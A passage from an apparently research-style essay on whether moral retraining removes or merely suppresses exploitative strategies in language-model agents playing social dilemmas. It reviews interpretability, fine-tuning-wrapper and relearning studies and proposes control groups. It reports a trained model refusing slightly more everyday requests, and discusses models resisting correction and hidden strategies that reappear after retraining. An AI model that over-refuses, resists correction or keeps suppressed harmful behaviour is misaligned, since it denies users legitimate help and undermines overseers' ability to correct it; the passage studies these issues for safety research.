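One reply is that a model can resist being made worse without also resisting being made better. Jagadeesh and colleagues included openness to correction among the traits they rewarded, and they tested how their model responded to different instructions. An instruction to act like a bad medical adviser lowered its average score by 0.119 points, compared with 0.251 for the model trained on the usual mixture. An instruction to act like a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09 points.

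This evidence is useful but only partly answers the objection. With the careful-adviser instruction, Jagadeesh and colleagues asked the model for more of what its training had already rewarded. They did not test whether it would give up something it had learned to do, as a real correction would require. They also changed the prompt, whereas a developer correcting a model would often train it again. The trained model refused slightly more everyday requests (2.7 per cent compared with 1.5 per cent), which suggests that some of its caution spread to cases where nobody wanted it. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn against locking in undesirable traits.

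Developers could also make the behaviour last by replaying stored examples in later training, instead of trying to make the network itself resistant to change. They can correct a stored example or leave it out of the next round of training, and the chemistry experiment suggests that behaviour may then change quickly. But anyone else who trains the model without those examples could change its behaviour just as quickly, which is hard to prevent if the weights are public.

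Brennan and colleagues would use fixed prohibitions only where the designer is sure of the rule, and let the agent keep learning where human judgement is uncertain or may change. In games, how sure the designer can be depends on how the rule is stated. Few people would want to revise a rule against taking points from a partner who has just cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. But a rule against the move called "defect" would need revising for Defective Coordination, where that move helps both players. The utilitarian Gemma agent had learned to choose the cooperative label whatever the payoffs, and the more durable that habit was, the more training it would take to correct.

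## Whether the old strategy is removed or suppressed

Two agents can play identically even if retraining has removed the old strategy from one and only suppressed it in the other. Suppose an agent defects with probability e^s / (1 + e^s), where s is its network's score for defection. In one agent, retraining has lowered this score from 3 to −2. In the other, the network still computes a score of 3, but retraining has added a part that subtracts 5 whenever the prompt resembles the training game. Both agents end up with −2 and defect in 12 per cent of their moves, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play that game. If something switches off the added part, the second agent will defect in 95 per cent of its moves, while the first will play as before.

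If retraining adds a learned override that suppresses the exploitative strategy, the agent still has that strategy. Tests with new labels and layouts can reveal an override that depends on particular wording, but not one that responds to any description of the game. Researchers therefore look inside the network or measure how easily the old behaviour comes back.

### Inside models that cooperate

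Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, report an override of this kind in four open chat models. They used the models as released, without retraining them with moral rewards, so their study shows what an override might look like but doesn't test the effects of moral retraining.

Each model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with 5 points instead of 4 for betraying a cooperator. The prompt asked each model to maximise its own payoff and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. When the models had to answer with a single word, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B, the smallest, cooperated in about 2 per cent of rounds.

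A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the outputs of earlier layers, to show which word the model would favour if processing stopped there. In Llama-3-8B, the first 24 of 32 layers favoured "Defect". The later layers shifted strongly towards "Cooperate", and the last layer partly reversed the shift. The table gives the probability of "Cooperate" for the three models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined this way.

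| Model | Highest late reading | Final reading | Play with one-word answers | Play after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 39% | Nearly always defects | Nearly always defects |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 82% | Always cooperates | Nearly always defects |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 59% | Always cooperates | Mostly defects |

The final readings fit the models' one-word answers, where only the model with a final reading below 50 per cent defected. The paper is wrong to claim that they match the order in which the models cooperate after step-by-step reasoning. It counts Llama-3-70B's distance of 0 from equilibrium as full cooperation, but on the paper's own scale 0 means constant defection.

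The early layers may have leaned towards defection simply because the word for it was repeated in the prompt. In the prompts used for these readings, both players had already defected for 5 to 24 rounds. Even if the early layers did compute the best move, defecting against a constant defector exploits nobody. The readings are therefore better evidence that later layers shift the output towards cooperation than that the model has a hidden exploitative strategy.

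The evidence that this push affects the model's choice is stronger. Each layer passes on a long list of numbers, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a pattern in that list, called a direction, that controlled the decision in Llama-3-8B. When they set the direction's strength at one layer to twenty different values, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0 at the lowest value to 92.5 per cent at the highest, and the model still wrote fluently. They also tested attention heads, the parts of the model that draw information from earlier words. Disabling the five heads that focused most on the partner's moves changed the probability by only about 4 percentage points, so those heads were not the source of the push.

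However, repeating the search on new prompts produced an almost unrelated direction that had little effect on the choice. The original direction does control the choice, but the method for finding it is not yet reliable.

Llama-3-8B already had the push towards cooperation before its developer trained it to follow instructions, and in that version no later layer reversed it. In this case the instruction training restrained cooperation, which is the opposite of what moral retraining is meant to do.

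### What happened with neutral labels

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The two versions below have the same payoffs and neither prompt names the game, so only the labels differ. The figures are average cooperation rates over a few runs.

| Model | "Cooperate" and "Defect" | "Circle" and "Square" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 72% |
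| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 47% |

Near-total cooperation ended in all four models, and Llama-3-8B's layers no longer showed the late swing towards cooperation. That model's defection had also depended on wording, since it cooperated in only 2 per cent of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma.

With the familiar words removed, however, the models played a noisy mixture of both moves rather than exploiting skilfully. Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, and Llama-3-70B in none. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a circuit triggered by words, "rather than missing competence", suppresses equilibrium play. Their results support the claim that words trigger the circuit, but not that the models are competent to play equilibria, except perhaps Qwen2.5-72B,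 which hardly ever cooperated in the six random games that were social dilemmas.

This trigger can't explain why the retrained Gemma agents cooperated, because Tennant and colleagues kept the words "cooperate" and "defect" out of their game prompts. An override learned from moral rewards would have to depend on other cues.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

The idea that fine-tuning covers old abilities instead of erasing them predates this study. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues call the part that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper". They trained small networks to count how often a letter such as "a" appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a network could succeed by counting "a" as before and adding 1. When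 the fine-tuning used small updates, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and damaged the ability to count "b".

Jain and colleagues also worked with models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in six ways to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, between 44 and 88 per cent of the stories had a twist, compared with 31 per cent for a control model that had not seen twists in its original training.

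Part of that gap was there from the start, because four of the six models had never fully stopped writing twists. The other two began with twists in 12 per cent of their stories, the same as the control. They reached 44 and 56 per cent after 30 steps, and 81 and 69 per cent after 300, when the control was at 44 per cent. This fairer comparison still suggests that some of the old ability had survived, but nearly all the percentages are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories.

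Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. In their theory, when a model is trained on a small amount of new data, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset. The pretraining dataset is far larger than the set of examples used to teach good behaviour, so the model loses the good behaviour first.

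To test this, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, followed by 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more safe or positive examples began the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. In the counting learner described by Brennan and colleagues, by contrast, longer good training delays a return to bad conduct. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is that it depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed.

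A retrained exploiter that sprang back would return to the model as it was before any game training, which is not the same as returning to defection. Gemma's selfish and moral phases each lasted 500 episodes, so a theory based on the amount of data doesn't predict which phase's effects would prevail. If fine-tuning mostly adds wrappers, Gemma's exploitative strategy was itself a wrapper, and moral training could have removed it or covered it with another. The wrapper studies make suppression plausible in Gemma but can't establish it.

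### Quick suppression and slow loss

Fine-tuning may hide an ability at first and erase it only if training continues much longer. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but they could still interpret them when the rules appeared in a prompt. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

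The time to suppress the behaviour was also inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, while the time to lose the underlying ability was inversely proportional to the square of the rate. At a tenth of the rate, suppression would take 10 times as long and loss 100 times as long. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random variation between batches of training data, which gradually shifts the weights. The loss continued at the same pace when they stopped training from further suppressing rules that were already suppressed. A strong enough pull towards the original weights prevented the loss.

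They found a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of English-only training, but lost its internal representation of French only later. When French was added back to the training data between those two points, the model immediately started writing it again.

A short, gentle retraining is therefore more likely to hide an ability than to erase it. Whether this applies to moral rewards is uncertain, because Luo and colleagues studied training on example text and left reinforcement learning for future work.

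### Relearning speed

Relearning speed is how quickly a retrained agent recovers the old strategy when the game reward returns. If a retrained agent goes back to defecting in 90 per cent of its moves after 100 episodes, while an agent that was never selfish takes 400 episodes to reach the same level, one possible explanation is that the exploitative strategy survived retraining.

A different starting point is another. In the one-number policy used earlier to explain why settled defectors are hard to retrain, let p now be the probability of defection. Each update moves the adjustable number in proportion to p(1 − p), and a given change in that number moves p by a further factor of p(1 − p). The probability therefore changes at a speed proportional to

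p² (1 − p)²

An agent that starts at 10 per cent defection reaches 90 per cent about 4.6 times as fast as one that starts at 1 per cent. This exceeds the fourfold gap in the example, even though this policy cannot retain a suppressed strategy. To allow for this, experimenters can start timing when both agents defect at the same rate.

The agents may also differ in how much training they have had or how well they know the answer format. The training program can also carry over information from earlier training, because common methods keep running averages of recent updates. Luo and colleagues reset these averages before testing how fast their networks relearned.

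Slow relearning doesn't prove that the old strategy is gone, either, because a deeply suppressed strategy could also return slowly. In the single run that Luo and colleagues used for this test, networks with intact internal representations relearned three of the grammar's four levels faster than a new network learned them. But they took longer than a new network on the simplest level, because training first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also slowed as fine-tuning went on, even before the representations began to fade.

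Combining relearning with a look inside the network gives better evidence. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) did this after editing a memorised secret out of a language model. The secret returned after one to three training steps, depending on which part of the network the edit had changed. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity, could still detect the secret perfectly. But information that a probe can read may not affect what the model does, a distinction that *Decoded but Unused* (2026) examines in a model's responses to moral dilemmas.

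Recovery after unrelated training would be stronger evidence that the old strategy was only suppressed than recovery under the game reward, because unrelated training could not have taught the strategy again. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that seemingly lost mathematical skill came back after brief training on chat answers from non-mathematical sources. A similar test for a game-playing agent would be to train it on something like email and check whether it starts defecting again. An agent that was never selfish should also get the same training, in case the training itself encourages defection.

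### Comparison groups

To find out whether moral retraining removes an exploitative strategy, researchers would need at least four groups of agents.

| Group | First phase | Second phase | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish then moral | Game reward | Moral reward | How the retrained agent behaves |
| Moral only | None | Moral reward | How fast an agent with no selfish past learns to defect |
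| Selfish throughout | Game reward | Game reward | How an agent plays when nothing has disturbed its strategy |
| Selfish then random | Game reward | Random reward | Whether any change of reward would have had the same effect |

All four groups would then train on the game reward with a partner who always cooperates, so that defection is the best response. If the retrained and moral-only agents started at the same rate of defection, and the retrained agents took up defection no faster, there would be little sign that the old strategy had survived. The moral-only agents would first need some practice with the answer format.

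The random rewards should have the same range as the moral ones and occur as often. If they made the agents cooperate just as much, the moral content of the reward would not explain the change. If they left the agents defecting, as seems likely, that group's relearning speed would mean little, because those agents would never have stopped defecting. Singh found that training with moral rewards, but not with random ones, made the largest model's behavior steadier under role instructions that conflicted with its training, although one kind of instruction still clearly worsened its conduct.

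Tennant and colleagues have already trained versions of the first three groups. Their experiment did not include the random-reward group or the final return to the game reward.

### Why the training run is what counts

Five trained agents that make 50 moves each produce 250 moves, but not 250 independent pieces of evidence about the training method. All the moves by one agent come from the same weights, so if its training happened to go badly, all 50 will reflect that. The effective number of observations is roughly

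n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of moves, m is the number made by each agent, and ρ is the correlation between moves by the same agent. With 250 moves, 50 per agent and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 10. If each agent always made the same move, it would give 5, the number of training runs.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat each 50-round game as one observation because its rounds depend on one another. That suits their question about how particular models play but would not suit a test of retraining, because repeated games with one model don't show what would happen if someone trained it again. Singh trained with five seeds but based the main significance test on 205 scenarios. That test supports the claim that the result would hold in similar scenarios, but it provides less evidence about whether the result would hold in new training runs.

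Five seeds per group are enough to detect a large effect. If all five retrained agents returned to defection sooner than all five moral-only agents, the probability of such a complete separation by chance, in either direction, would be 1 in 126. With a standard statistical test, five seeds per group give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between groups of two standard deviations. If relearning times had a standard deviation of 100 episodes across seeds, the 300-episode difference in the invented example would be easy to detect. The test would miss a 100-episode difference more than two-thirds of the time, and researchers would need about 17 seeds per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

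Five seeds are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If moral retraining left the exploitative strategy in place in one run out of ten, all five runs would still succeed 59 per cent of the time. Even if the true failure rate were 45 per cent, all five would succeed about 5 per cent of the time.
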